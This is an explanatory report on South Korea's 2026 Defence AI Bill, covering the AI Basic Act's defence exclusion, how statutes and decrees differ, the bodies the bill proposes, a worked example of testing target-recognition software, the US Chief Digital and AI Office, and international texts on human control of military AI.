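# South Korea's 2026 bill on military artificial intelligence

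## South Korean law and policy on military AI before January 2026

On 27 January 2026, 33 members of South Korea's National Assembly filed the Defence AI Bill (국방인공지능법안), which covers the military use of artificial intelligence. They announced it on 2 February and called it the country's first law devoted to AI in defence. The signatories, led by Yu Yong-weon and Boo Seung-chan, came from both the ruling Democratic Party and the largest opposition party, the People Power Party. According to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026), the sponsors wanted a national strategy for developing defence AI and a legal framework for using it safely and responsibly. They also pointed out that South Korea's general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, which had come into force on 22 January, does not cover defence.

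Defence AI covers any AI system that the armed forces or the defence ministry use, from software that drafts memos to software that picks out targets. *국방 AI 핵심기술개발 현황 분석과 발전 방안 고찰* (Kim, 2023), a survey of South Korean defence AI research, describes the three stages in which the ministry expected the technology to develop. In the recognition stage, software reads images from small satellites or finds moving targets in several video feeds at once. In the judgement stage, it analyses the state of a battle. In the decision stage, it assesses threats and proposes a course of action to the commander, for instance in air defence. Among other topics, the survey also covers software that identifies how weapons break down and a large group of projects that pair crewed vehicles with uncrewed ones.

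A single law on defence AI has to cover this whole range, even though the consequences of errors vary widely within it. A false figure from a memo assistant wastes a few hours of work, but an air defence system that mistakes an airliner for a hostile aircraft may kill everyone on board.

### From bill to law

Filing a bill takes only ten members of the National Assembly, so one with 33 names easily meets the requirement. The Speaker sends the bill to the standing committee for its subject, in this case the National Defense Committee. A subcommittee reviews the text and may merge it with rival bills. For an entirely new law, the committee normally also holds a public hearing. If the committee approves the bill, it goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks its wording and its consistency with existing statutes, and then to the full chamber for a vote. If the bill passes,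 the president has 15 days to promulgate it or send it back. After promulgation, the president issues an enforcement decree, which sets detailed rules under the statute and does not require a vote by the Assembly.

Lawmakers introduced the first version of the AI Basic Act in July 2020, according to the OECD's entry on the law, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A subcommittee passed a consolidated text in February 2023, but the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recounts these events from the perspective of the digital rights groups that had opposed the bill. In the next Assembly, the science committee held a hearing on 24 September 2024, merged 19 bills after only two subcommittee meetings, and passed the result on 26 November. The Legislation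 and Judiciary Committee approved it on 17 December and the full chamber on 26 December. The Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025 and took effect together with its decree on 22 January 2026.

Lawmakers took more than four years to get a text out of committee and one month to take it from there to the final vote. If the Defence AI Bill follows the same pattern, it will spend the most time in the National Defense Committee. If it is still there when the current Assembly's term ends in May 2028, it will lapse, as the AI bill of 2023 did.

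### The AI Basic Act and its defence exclusion

Much of the AI Basic Act promotes the AI industry. It provides for a national AI plan every three years, gives a legal basis to a presidential AI committee and an AI safety institute, and lets the government support research, training data, data centres and start-ups. The Act's backers in the Assembly estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of it is devoted to promotion, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026).

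The remainder consists of duties, and they fall on whoever provides AI to others. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists them:

- Providers of generative AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and must label what it produces.
- Providers of "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, must also give advance notice. They need a plan for managing risks, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users and people who supervise the system, and they must keep the paperwork for five years.
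- Providers of the very largest models must assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life cycle and report the results to the science ministry. The threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that make up a training run, and two further conditions concern how advanced the model is and how widely it affects basic rights.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the science ministry has granted a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. The act defines high-impact AI by a list of fields. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), these are energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, criminal investigation with biometric data, hiring, lending, transport, government decisions about individuals and the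 grading of schoolchildren. The list includes no military uses, though the government may add fields by decree.

According to a summary by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, Article 4 of the Act exempts AI "developed or used solely for national defense or security purposes", provided that a presidential decree specifies those purposes. Chambers' *A New Era for AI* gives the wording as "developed and used". The difference matters for any product that a company first made for civilians.

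In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), released on 12 November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT explained that Article 2 of the draft defines which tasks count as national defence and national security. Whether a system is excluded from the Act therefore depends on the task it performs. The ministry's summary names no official or body to decide whether a particular system qualifies, and it describes no procedure for getting a ruling. For high-impact AI, by contrast, the draft lets a provider ask the ministry for a ruling, and the ministry has 30 days to answer, which it can extend once by another 30. In practice, the first judgement on the exclusion probably falls to whoever builds or runs the system, which for military AI means the defence ministry, the intelligence service and their suppliers.

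Sources give different reasons for the exclusion. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, traces it to an assumption that other agencies already handle defence and security, and that civilian rules fit those fields badly. The science ministry noted that the European Union's AI Act makes a similar exception. Chang and colleagues write that the clause was added at the request of the National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, but they cite no document for this. The claim is plausible and does not contradict the official reasons, since an agency that finds civilian rules unsuitable would have good reason to ask for an exemption.

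Kim Yong-min, a Democratic Party member, objected to the clause in the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December 2024, two weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly voted it down. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, Kim complained that leaving the definition to a presidential decree "means broadly excluding everything". Kim said that lawmakers' locations had been tracked during martial law, and asked whether the exclusion could cover such uses. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that the Act was meant to be a basic law and that defence could have its own law if it needed one. Kim then proposed adding defence AI to the high-impact list. Yoo gave the same answer, and the committee approved the bill that morning with the exclusion intact.

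Chang and colleagues object that nobody had said when the separate law would come, which Yoo's answer does not address. The Assembly could have avoided a gap by covering defence AI in the general Act and letting a special law replace those rules later. Instead, the gap opened on the day the Act took effect. The follow-up law that Yoo had spoken of was still only a proposal when the 33 lawmakers filed it, thirteen months after the exchange. CSIS adds that, besides the missing safeguards, there was no clear legal basis outside the Act for using AI in defence, and that the government struggles to build a solid strategy without one.

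### One language model in three places

For example, one company might sell a large language model, and another might turn it into a product that summarises patients' records and suggests what a doctor could check next.

In the case of a civilian hospital, both companies are providers under the Act, the first as a developer and the second as what Shin & Kim call a deployer. The product generates text, so the duties to notify and to label apply. Health care is on the high-impact list, but a system qualifies as high-impact only if it can also significantly affect life, safety or rights. Software that proposes diagnoses would very likely qualify, while software that tidies up appointment letters would be unlikely to. The company that sells the software must make this assessment beforehand and can ask the science ministry to confirm it. If the product counts as a digital medical device, meeting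 the duties of the separate law on such devices also satisfies the corresponding duties under the Act.

A hospital that uses AI in diagnosis has no obligations under the AI Basic Act. Lee (2025), in the newspaper report *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, explains that such hospitals count only as "users" and do not even have to explain their use of AI. Patients have more protection on paper, because the Act's basic principles include a right to a meaningful explanation where AI affects life or safety, but Chang and colleagues point out that the Act does not give affected people specific remedies.

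A general-purpose model used in a military hospital is plainly not for defence alone, and neither is a medical product if the company sells the identical thing to civilian hospitals. On a strict reading of "solely", both stay under the Act and both companies keep the same obligations. The answer is less clear if the defence ministry orders a special version, built on soldiers' medical records, that only military doctors will use. One can argue that treating a soldier's pneumonia is a defence task because it keeps the army fit to fight, or that it is ordinary medicine. The wording of Article 4 supports either view, and the answer depends on how broadly one reads the decree's list of tasks. The case for exclusion is weaker if the hospital also admits civilians.

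*통합적 접근의 명암* (Kim and Omaar 2025), an Information Technology and Innovation Foundation study of the Act, includes government bodies in its summary of who counts as an "AI business operator". If the exclusion fails, the ministry might therefore owe a provider's duties for software that it builds and supplies to its own hospitals. It could avoid the duties to notify and label by showing that the use is purely internal, but that exception does not extend to the high-impact duties.

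If the army installs the same model in a command system on a closed network, to summarise intelligence reports and rank possible responses for a commander, the system is used only for defence. Under the "developed or used" reading, none of the Act's duties then apply, so nobody has to label the system's output, write a risk plan or appoint a person to supervise it. Under the "developed and used" reading, one could argue that the Act still covers the model itself, because the company developed it for the general market, but not the army's own additions. The science ministry seems very unlikely to press that argument against the general staff.

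On either reading, the developer keeps its duties towards civilian customers. The army benefits a little from those duties, for instance when a developer tests a very large model for dangerous behaviour. But they do not address the questions an officer would ask, such as how often the model misreads a report or who checks its ranking before anyone acts on it. None of the Act's rules need apply to a list of strike options, even though the strictest of them can apply to a note in a hospital file.

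### Plans, a centre and a review meeting

Before 2026, statutes on weapons procurement, military information systems and defence research applied to defence AI as they did to radios and radar. Kim notes, for example, that defence technology planning is based on an act to promote innovation in defence science. But for AI specifically, the defence ministry relied on plans and internal rules.

In December 2019 the government published a national AI strategy, under which the defence ministry took on three tasks: AI training for all service members, a shared AI platform, and a data centre with software to support command. Progress was slow. According to Kim, the work was scattered across the services and agencies, and nobody had the authority to coordinate it. In July 2022 the ministry responded with the three-stage model and a proposal for a defence AI centre. The basic plan for Defence Innovation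 4.0, the Yoon government's programme to make the forces rely less on troop numbers and more on advanced technology, followed in March 2023. The AI centre opened in April 2024 inside the Agency for Defense Development, the state's weapons laboratory. Its job was to combine the planning, data management and development that the services had been doing separately, and to advance the teaming of crewed and uncrewed systems.

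Of 837 core defence technology projects under way or in preparation, Kim counted 192 in AI and crewed-uncrewed teaming, with a combined budget of about 2.1 trillion won. The same survey reports an expert assessment that placed South Korean military AI at 77.9 per cent of the US level, or 4.1 years behind. The country's civilian AI scored 81.7 per cent and was 2.4 years behind. Kim attributes much of the military's lag behind domestic companies to rules that are not specific to AI. Secrecy regulations for closed military networks kept the forces from building the large datasets that machine learning needs. Even a commercial security product had to pass a check that took three months or more, and a new system took about five years or longer to go from first review to production. The ministry's timetable for reforming the security rules ran to 2027.

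After Yoon lost office in 2025, the new president, Lee Jae-myung, rebuilt the existing presidential AI committee as the National AI Strategy Committee. *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim, describes the presidential decree of 4 September 2025 that made the change. The committee gained the task of coordinating AI policy between ministries, and the defence minister gained a seat. One of its eight subcommittees deals with defence and security. The committee's national action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), has twelve strategic areas, the tenth of which is a defence force built on AI. CSIS, writing after the presidential election but before this reorganisation, had criticised ministries and working groups for operating in parallel with unclear roles. A separate consultative group on AI security, with the intelligence service as its lead coordinator, had started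 work only in March 2025.

The Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) describes a meeting on 18 November 2025 to review the defence tasks in the action plan and the projects for 2026. The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, chaired the meeting of about 30 officials, including the vice chiefs of the services and the chair of the committee's defence subcommittee. In the short term, the ministry wanted to use AI to improve administration, run a scheme to bring AI applications into use quickly, and train more specialists. Its longer-term goals were an "AI policy staff" to support the minister's decisions, an "AI combat staff" to assist commanders in the field, and a steady supply of AI-equipped weapons. The account deals only with capability and mentions no rules for testing these systems, stopping them or assigning responsibility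 when they fail, although an AI combat staff would work close to decisions about the use of force.

At the same meeting, Ahn said the hurry was necessary because troop numbers were falling and AI had become an essential element of military strength. The defence ministry told the lawmaker Choo Mi-ae in August 2025 that the armed forces had about 450,000 members, a fifth fewer than six years earlier. Numbers are falling because a low birth rate shrinks each year's intake of conscripts, and no government can reverse that quickly. North Korea has an estimated 1.28 million soldiers, according to South Korea's 2022 defence white paper. Some of them have fought for Russia against Ukraine since late 2024, and CSIS notes that drones in that war already use AI to recognise targets.

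### What a statute can do that a plan cannot

The ministry could do all this without a special law, but it needs one because a statute ranks above plans, directives and presidential decrees. A plan states what the government intends to do. A directive is a minister's order to the minister's own organisation. A presidential decree carries more weight and applies across the government, but it has to stay within the statutes, which only the Assembly can pass.

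A defence ministry directive cannot bind other parts of government. The defence minister can order an army unit to share its data, but cannot order the science ministry to reserve computing power or the intelligence service to speed up a security check. A statute can create such obligations. Kim and Omaar explain that under Article 8 of the AI Basic Act, when the presidential committee recommends a change in the rules, the ministry concerned must draw up a plan to implement it. A directive also does not bind a private supplier that has signed no contract, and it gives citizens outside the military no rights to rely on.

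Whether funding requires a statute is less clear-cut. The Ministry of Government Legislation's *입법예고기간 단축 확인서* (2026) records a small case from April 2026. The defence ministry wanted to pay its cyber specialists an allowance from 2027, but the budget ministry refused to include it until the payment had a basis in law. The defence ministry therefore set about amending a decree, and asked for a shortened consultation because it would otherwise miss the year's budget. A plan would not have been enough, but a decree was, so no new statute was necessary. The 2.1 trillion won of research projects also received funding without any law on AI. A statute gives the ministry a standing claim to bring to each year's budget talks, but does not guarantee the sum.

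The government can also create new offices by decree. At the start of 2026, the defence ministry gained an assistant minister to support the development and use of AI and other advanced technology. The ministry's *방위사업법 시행령 일부개정령안* (2026), a draft that adjusts the procurement rules to the new post, shows that the government created the post by amending the decree on the ministry's organisation. The Assembly was not involved. The government can therefore change much of its own organisation by decree, but it cannot set up a body with powers over people or companies outside government unless a statute supplies those powers.

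The case for a statute seems strongest on durability. Defence Innovation 4.0 was the flagship plan of a president who was out of office two years after it appeared. The ministry's account of its November 2025 review meeting does not mention the plan and uses the new government's term, "defense AX" (AI transformation). Much of the work continued, including crewed-uncrewed teaming, but a programme whose name and sponsor change with each president is a poor basis for weapons that take five years or more to reach the troops. The presidential AI committee has a more durable basis. Lee Jae-myung reshaped it by decree in September 2025, and on 30 December the Assembly passed an amendment to the AI Basic Act, which he promulgated on 20 January 2026. Article 7 of the Act now uses the committee's new name in the official English text published by KLRI (2026), the state's legislation research institute.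 The next president can rewrite the decree alone, but would need a majority in the Assembly to change the Act. That makes change harder but does not prevent it, since the AI Basic Act went through two rounds of amendment before it took effect.

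## What the Defence AI Bill would create and require

The Defence AI Bill would create a committee, a policy centre and a research institute for defence AI, and require the government to draw up and carry out a basic plan every three years, according to Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026), a news agency report from the day of the announcement. The report gives the bill's aim as the stable operation of defence AI throughout its life cycle, from early research through deployment to later management.

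The public accounts outline the bill but do not give the text of its articles. Neither Lokmat Times nor MLex explains how the bill defines defence AI, who would sit on the committee, or what a developer or commander would have to do at each stage of the life cycle. They mention no specific support for data, training or industry, and no penalties, exemptions or start date. Much of the bill's effect depends on these details, although existing South Korean law limits what some of them can be.

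### The sponsors and their reasons

Yu Yong-weon, of the People Power Party, spent about three decades covering the military for the newspaper Chosun Ilbo before entering the Assembly in 2024. Boo Seung-chan, of the Democratic Party, is a former air force officer who served as the defence ministry's spokesperson under President Moon Jae-in.

Yu argues for the bill mainly on grounds of military capability. Yu said in the press release that it would provide a framework "to systematize defence AI as a key capability of national security" and keep its use in operations stable. *국방 AI 골든타임, 핵심은 '속도전'* (류은주, 2026), an article on the technology site ZDNet Korea, covers a defence AI conference that Yu hosted at the Assembly in July 2026. The keynote speaker, Eugene Choi, urged the country to stop delaying. Choi runs the Korean branch of Shield AI, an American company that makes autonomy software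 for military drones, and so has a commercial interest in the advice.

Boo calls AI a core strategic asset, but mainly emphasises that the bill "provides a foundational framework rather than focusing on regulation". Boo says it keeps principles and accountability to a minimum so that the forces can use AI stably.

In the written proposal, however, the sponsors complained that no separate law systematically regulated the development, operation and safety management of defence AI, according to MLex. A law with minimum principles would only partly meet that complaint, but the bill could leave the working rules to presidential decrees and ministry directives, which is probably what Boo means by a framework. *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화* (이종윤, 2026) reports that the defence ministry told lawmakers in October that it wanted the law to make the development and operation of AI safe and reliable.

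There are good reasons to keep such a law short. If it fixed a test method for image recognition today, that method might be out of date before the first system reached a unit. Some rules will have to be secret, since a public law cannot list the conditions in which a sensor fails. Rival parties can also agree more easily on new offices than on prohibitions.

The drawback is that the defence ministry would probably write most of the rules that govern it. Kim Yong-min made a similar complaint about the AI Basic Act.

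### How much a decree could add

Article 75 of South Korea's constitution lets the president issue decrees on matters that an Act delegates within a specific scope, and on matters necessary to enforce an Act. A law with very little detail therefore limits what the decree that follows it can cover.

This matters little for soldiers and ministry officials, whom the defence minister can bind by directive, but much more for suppliers. If the bill says only that defence AI should be safe and accountable, a decree probably could not force every supplier to open its training data to military inspectors. The ministry could write that duty into its contracts, but it would have to negotiate it each time and rely on the main contractor to pass it on to subcontractors.

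Penalties are even more restricted, because criminal punishment and administrative fines both need a basis in statute. If the Assembly leaves them out, the government cannot add them by decree. Officers could still be punished under military criminal law and disciplinary rules. But those rules cover conduct such as disobedience and neglect of duty, and do not obviously apply to a company that omits a test it was not required to carry out.

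If the bill sets no start date, it will take effect 20 days after promulgation under the constitution. A law that creates three bodies would normally allow longer. The AI Basic Act allowed a year, and Lee judges that the government's preparations during that year were insufficient. The AI Policy Center, one of the bodies the Act provides for, opened on 30 June 2026, more than five months after the Act took effect (강성전, 2026, *인공지능정책센터 출범*).

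### Three bodies and a plan

The bill is structured much like the AI Basic Act, which also has a committee, a policy centre, an institute and a three-year plan. The armed forces already have bodies that do some of the same work.

| Defence AI Bill | Counterpart in the AI Basic Act | What defence already has |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on key defence AI policies | National AI Strategy Committee | That committee's defence and security subcommittee; the Defense Project Promotion Committee |
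| Policy centre | AI Policy Center | The ministry's AI planning bureau |
| Research institute | AI Safety Institute | The Defence AI Technology Research Institute |
| Basic plan every three years | AI basic plan for 2026–2028 | The defence section of the same plan |

According to Lokmat Times, the bill's committee would "deliberate and decide", which suggests more than an advisory role. How far its decisions would reach depends on its place in the government. If the defence minister chairs it, it will resemble the Defense Project Promotion Committee, which the minister also chairs and which decides on major weapons programmes. The new assistant minister in charge of AI is already due to join that committee under the ministry's draft procurement decree, taking the seat that the director general for force policy used to hold.

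A committee under the president or prime minister could more easily settle disputes between the defence ministry, the science ministry and the intelligence service. But the presidential National AI Strategy Committee is already responsible for coordinating those ministries. The sponsors' talk of managing defence AI "at the national level" suggests that the new committee would sit above the ministries, but does not confirm it. The Strategy Committee has not objected to another committee working in its field. At its first-anniversary meeting on 8 September 2026, it promised to support the bill's early enactment and the development of AI models specialised for defence (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*).

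The proposed research institute has the clearest potential for duplication, because the Agency for Defense Development already has a Defence AI Technology Research Institute. *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제* (정, 2026) reports a speech by that institute's head, Kwak Ki-ho, who argued that future wars will depend less on who has the better weapons than on who can connect data and judge it fastest, so that scattered weapons fight as one force. The bill's sponsors make a similar case, and Kwak's institute is already working on the problem.

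The AI Basic Act offers a way round the problem by letting the science minister either establish an AI Policy Center or designate one. The centre opened at the National Information Society Agency, an existing public body. If the Defence AI Bill contains a similar option, Kwak's institute could take on the new role and gain a statutory basis. If the bill requires a new organisation, it will compete with Kwak's institute for the same specialists.

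A second institute would be easier to justify if it tested systems and did not build them. The Agency for Defense Development develops weapons, so it has an interest in seeing its own products pass tests. The AI Safety Institute, the civilian counterpart, studies risks. The sponsors have not made clear in public whether the defence institute would also study risks or would develop technology, yet this choice affects safety more than the number of institutes does.

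The national action plan of February 2026 also serves as the AI basic plan for 2026 to 2028. Its first draft took three months and about 100 meetings, so even if the Assembly passed the Defence AI Bill at the end of 2026, the first defence plan would be unlikely to appear before 2027, partway through the national plan's term. The same projects could then have two sets of targets and deadlines, unless the drafters deliberately match them.

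A separate defence plan would still be worth having, because the AI Basic Act does not apply to purely military AI and so gives weak legal support to the defence section of a plan made under it. The Defence AI Bill would require the government to write and implement a defence plan, and lawmakers could hold ministers to that every three years.

The bill's definitions raise a similar question of consistency with the AI Basic Act. *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026) reports that the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation on 6 November 2026 that gives priority to the AI Basic Act. *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* (조벼리, 2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, as explaining that ministries would follow the framework when they write or amend their own laws, so that companies can predict the rules. It is unclear how far the framework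 applies to the Defence AI Bill, which comes from lawmakers rather than a ministry and concerns systems that the AI Basic Act leaves out. But a company that sells one image-recognition model to both a port operator and the navy would benefit if "AI system" and "developer" meant the same thing in both laws.

### A target-recognition system from research to withdrawal

Suppose the army wants software that finds mobile missile launchers in drone images. Engineers train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures. The network then marks regions of each new image and scores how closely each region resembles a launcher. If a score passes a threshold, the software alerts an operator.

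The basic plan could make the project a research priority, and the new institute could carry it out or commission it. The Agency for Defense Development can already do this work under defence research law. The project's first difficulty would be getting data, because pictures of North Korean launchers are scarce, often secret, and spread across several services and agencies. The bill's committee could help if it had the power to order the services and agencies that hold them to share them, but the sponsors have not said publicly that it would.

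At the requirement stage, a service asks for a weapon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether the forces need it. The Ministry of National Defense's *방위사업법 시행규칙 일부개정령안* (2026) explains a change to this stage that was due to start on 1 July 2026. To save time, the new procedure combines the request, the preliminary study and the check of the requirement, which used to follow one another. For AI, someone should also ask how many errors the army can tolerate and whether enough data exists to train the system. The faster procedure leaves less time for anyone to think of these questions, so the Defence AI Bill could require them and leave the details to a decree or directive.

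**Testing.** Suppose the software detects 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. In a test with 100 launchers and 100 lorries, it raises 97 alerts, and 95 of them are correct. In the field, the drones might film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The software again finds 95 launchers, but it also flags 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles. About two in three alerts are false, though the software has not changed.

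A useful testing rule would therefore have to specify a realistic mix of vehicles as well as a pass mark. Currently, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration, the state's weapons-buying agency, manages development contracts, and the military evaluates whether a weapon meets its requirement. The policy centre could draft a common standard for AI and the research institute could run an independent test, but the published outline doesn't assign them these tasks.

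When the system is deployed, the unit using it has to choose the alert threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more launchers. A brigade under rocket fire will want a different setting from one watching a quiet border, so a decree that set a single figure would be a mistake. A decree could instead name the rank of officer who may change the setting and require a record of each change. The bill's accountability principles would matter most at this stage, particularly for the person who decides how to respond to an alert.

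**Monitoring.** Snow, new camouflage or a different drone camera can all reduce accuracy. The developer responds by retraining the network on new images, but the retrained network differs from the one that passed the test. It may recognise launchers in snow but start to confuse them with fuel tankers. Requiring a full evaluation for every update would leave units using software for months that the developer knows to be worse, while requiring none would soon make the original test a poor guide to how the software performs. One solution is to check small updates quickly against a fixed set of images and fully test large ones, but somebody has to define "small". A law that covers the whole life cycle could improve most on rules written for radars and guns in how it handles updates, because radars and guns change much less often.

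The bill may also cover the withdrawal of AI systems, since the sponsors' outline extends to management after deployment. Removing the software from the drones is easier than deciding who keeps the training images, which may reveal what South Korean sensors can see, and whether a flawed network may be used as the starting point for its successor. Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the system early if it performs badly. The operating unit has the best evidence of failure, but it may be reluctant to give up its only tool. The committee could overrule the unit but would probably meet too seldom to do so in time, so the ministry or the Joint Chiefs would be a more practical choice.

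### Whether the bill is the first

According to Lokmat Times, the lawmakers describe the bill as the first to manage defence AI comprehensively and at the national level. It would not be the first law to affect military AI, since older statutes on defence research and information systems already do so.

The sponsors' claim is well supported if it refers to laws in force, since the Assembly had still not passed the separate defence law that the science minister spoke of in 2024. It is less certain if it refers to bills, because most bills in the Assembly never become law, and an earlier member could have filed a similar one that lapsed. The only evidence on this point is the sponsors' own statement.

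The idea of giving defence AI a legal basis is older than the bill. Kim wrote in 2023 that the ministry was setting up its defence AI centre partly to prepare for laws and institutions.

### The US Chief Digital and AI Office

Before the bill, responsibility for defence AI was spread across several offices. The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced* (2025) describes a ministry conference on defence AI that the vice minister chaired in August 2025. Officials with a stake in the subject included the director general for resource management, the director general for force policy and the Joint Chiefs' head of command, control and communications. The ministry also has a chief AI officer of vice-ministerial rank, who sits on a government-wide council of such officers.

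The United States dealt with a similar problem by merging offices. In December 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which began work in 2022. It absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and other data and software units. *미국 국방부 CDAO (인공지능최고책임자)* (김, 2026) puts the total at five organisations. One official led the office and reported directly to the deputy secretary.

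In *AI 시대 미국 국방부 '최고 디지털 및 인공지능 사무소(CDAO)'의 등장과 역할 변화*, 장 and 최 divide the development of the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) into three phases. The office defined its role and combined its parts in 2022, extended its influence in 2023, and became established in the department and widened its network of partners in 2024. They recommend that South Korea also put one "control tower" in charge of defence AI strategy, and build shared data systems and a scheme for certifying data and models jointly with allies.

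The Defence AI Bill would add three bodies, according to its published outline, whereas the Pentagon combined five organisations into one. Neither Lokmat Times nor MLex mentions abolishing or merging any existing office. Adding bodies can still improve coordination if one of them can overrule the rest. Otherwise, the bill would only add three participants to a meeting like the one held in August 2025.

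The CDAO's later history is a reason not to expect too much from a merger. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, so its head no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. In January 2026, according to 김, the department issued a new AI strategy, ordered a rebuild of its Advana data platform, and brought six innovation bodies together in a reorganisation. It treated data hoarding as a security threat and gave its organisations 30 days to send the CDAO a list of all their data assets.

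The order gave the office a strong tool, but it also shows that parts of the American military were still keeping data to themselves four years after the merger. 김 warns that most of the evidence on the CDAO comes from US government documents, which tend to emphasise successes and understate failures. This makes the admission about data more credible than the claims of progress.

To unify anything, a South Korean committee would similarly need the right to demand an inventory by a deadline, and staff to pursue those who miss it. The closest equivalent to the CDAO is probably the ministry's new assistant minister and AI planning bureau. 이종윤 reports that their job is to coordinate the whole process from acquisition to operation. If the bill made that bureau the committee's secretariat, the committee would have staff to carry out its decisions. If the policy centre did the same coordinating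 work with a separate staff, the armed services would answer to two offices and could play one off against the other.

A statute would protect the South Korean bodies from a demotion like the CDAO's, but it would also make a poor design harder to correct. The Pentagon could reorganise its AI office after three years without a new law from Congress, whereas South Korea's defence ministry would need the National Assembly to amend the statute.

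## Human control and responsibility: the bill beside South Korea's international positions, 2023 to 2026

The sponsors of the Defence AI Bill want to keep its principles and accountability rules to a minimum, but the South Korean government has accepted far more internationally. Between February 2023 and October 2026, it endorsed four international texts on military AI and, with the Netherlands, led a series of UN resolutions on it. All of them deal in some way with human control, meaning that people can understand, direct and stop a military AI system and answer for its use. None is legally binding, but they show what the government considers responsible, which makes them a fairer standard for the bill than an ideal law that no country has passed.

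### What South Korea has endorsed

The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorsed the first summit's "Call to Action" agreed that humans remain responsible and accountable when they use military AI, that systems need adequate testing, and that each state should develop a national framework for them. They said little about the legality of weapons beyond repeating that existing international law applies. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counts more than 50 endorsing states. Reuters journalist Joyce Lee (2024) puts the number at around 60 in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*.

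At the same summit, the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version dates from November 2023, and nearly 60 states, including South Korea, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Its commitments are more specific. Armed forces should carry out legal reviews, and senior officials should oversee any use with serious consequences, including in weapons. Each system should have a well-defined purpose and pass rigorous tests for that purpose throughout its life cycle. Armed forces should keep checking the safety features of any system that continues learning after deployment, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. The commitment on human control is less detailed, requiring only that military AI stay within a responsible human chain of command and that staff have enough training to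 judge its output for themselves.

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in September 2024. According to Lee, 96 countries sent government representatives. More than 60 states endorsed the resulting "Blueprint for Action", including the United States but not China. The Blueprint has the strongest wording of these texts on human control. The endorsing states agreed to maintain appropriate human involvement, including human judgement and control over the use of force, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that responsibility can never pass to a machine, and they supported testing protocols and effective procedures for legal review.

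The third summit opened in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 February 2026, two days after the Korean lawmakers announced their bill. *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reports that 35 of the 85 participating states endorsed the outcome document during the summit. RSIS counted 40 by late February, and by July the official list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) had grown to 45. The list includes South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. RSIS notes that every earlier REAIM text had the support of at least one of those two. A Reuters report in Dawn attributes part of the reluctance to tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some governments wary of signing anything jointly.

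The document, *Pathways to Action*, which REAIM (2026) published, has 28 paragraphs and goes into more practical detail than its predecessors:

- **Human control.** AI that supports decisions should not replace human judgement. How closely people need to be involved depends on the situation, the system's function and abilities, and human factors such as training and fatigue.
- **Testing.** States should write testing requirements into their procurement rules, certify systems where appropriate, and tie each system to the uses for which someone has tested it.
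- **Legal review.** States should review AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare, in line with their existing obligations.
- **Accountability.** States and individuals answer for omissions as well as actions. States should keep audit trails and have a mechanism for reporting incidents. The text also encourages clear chains of command and a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer.

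The 2026 text is weaker than the Blueprint on human control, however. It does not mention nuclear weapons, and it refers to human "involvement" and "judgement" but not to control over the use of force. Many of its provisions also allow states to do nothing, since states need only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command.

The UN resolution has much broader support. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted it for the third year running on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in favour, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. Such resolutions then go to the full Assembly, which can recommend action but not require it. The first version, from 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments'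 views. The 2026 version provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use. The resolution mainly keeps states talking, and it has no testing standard or accountability procedure like those in the REAIM text. That probably helps explain why almost four times as many states support it.

### Article 36 and software that changes

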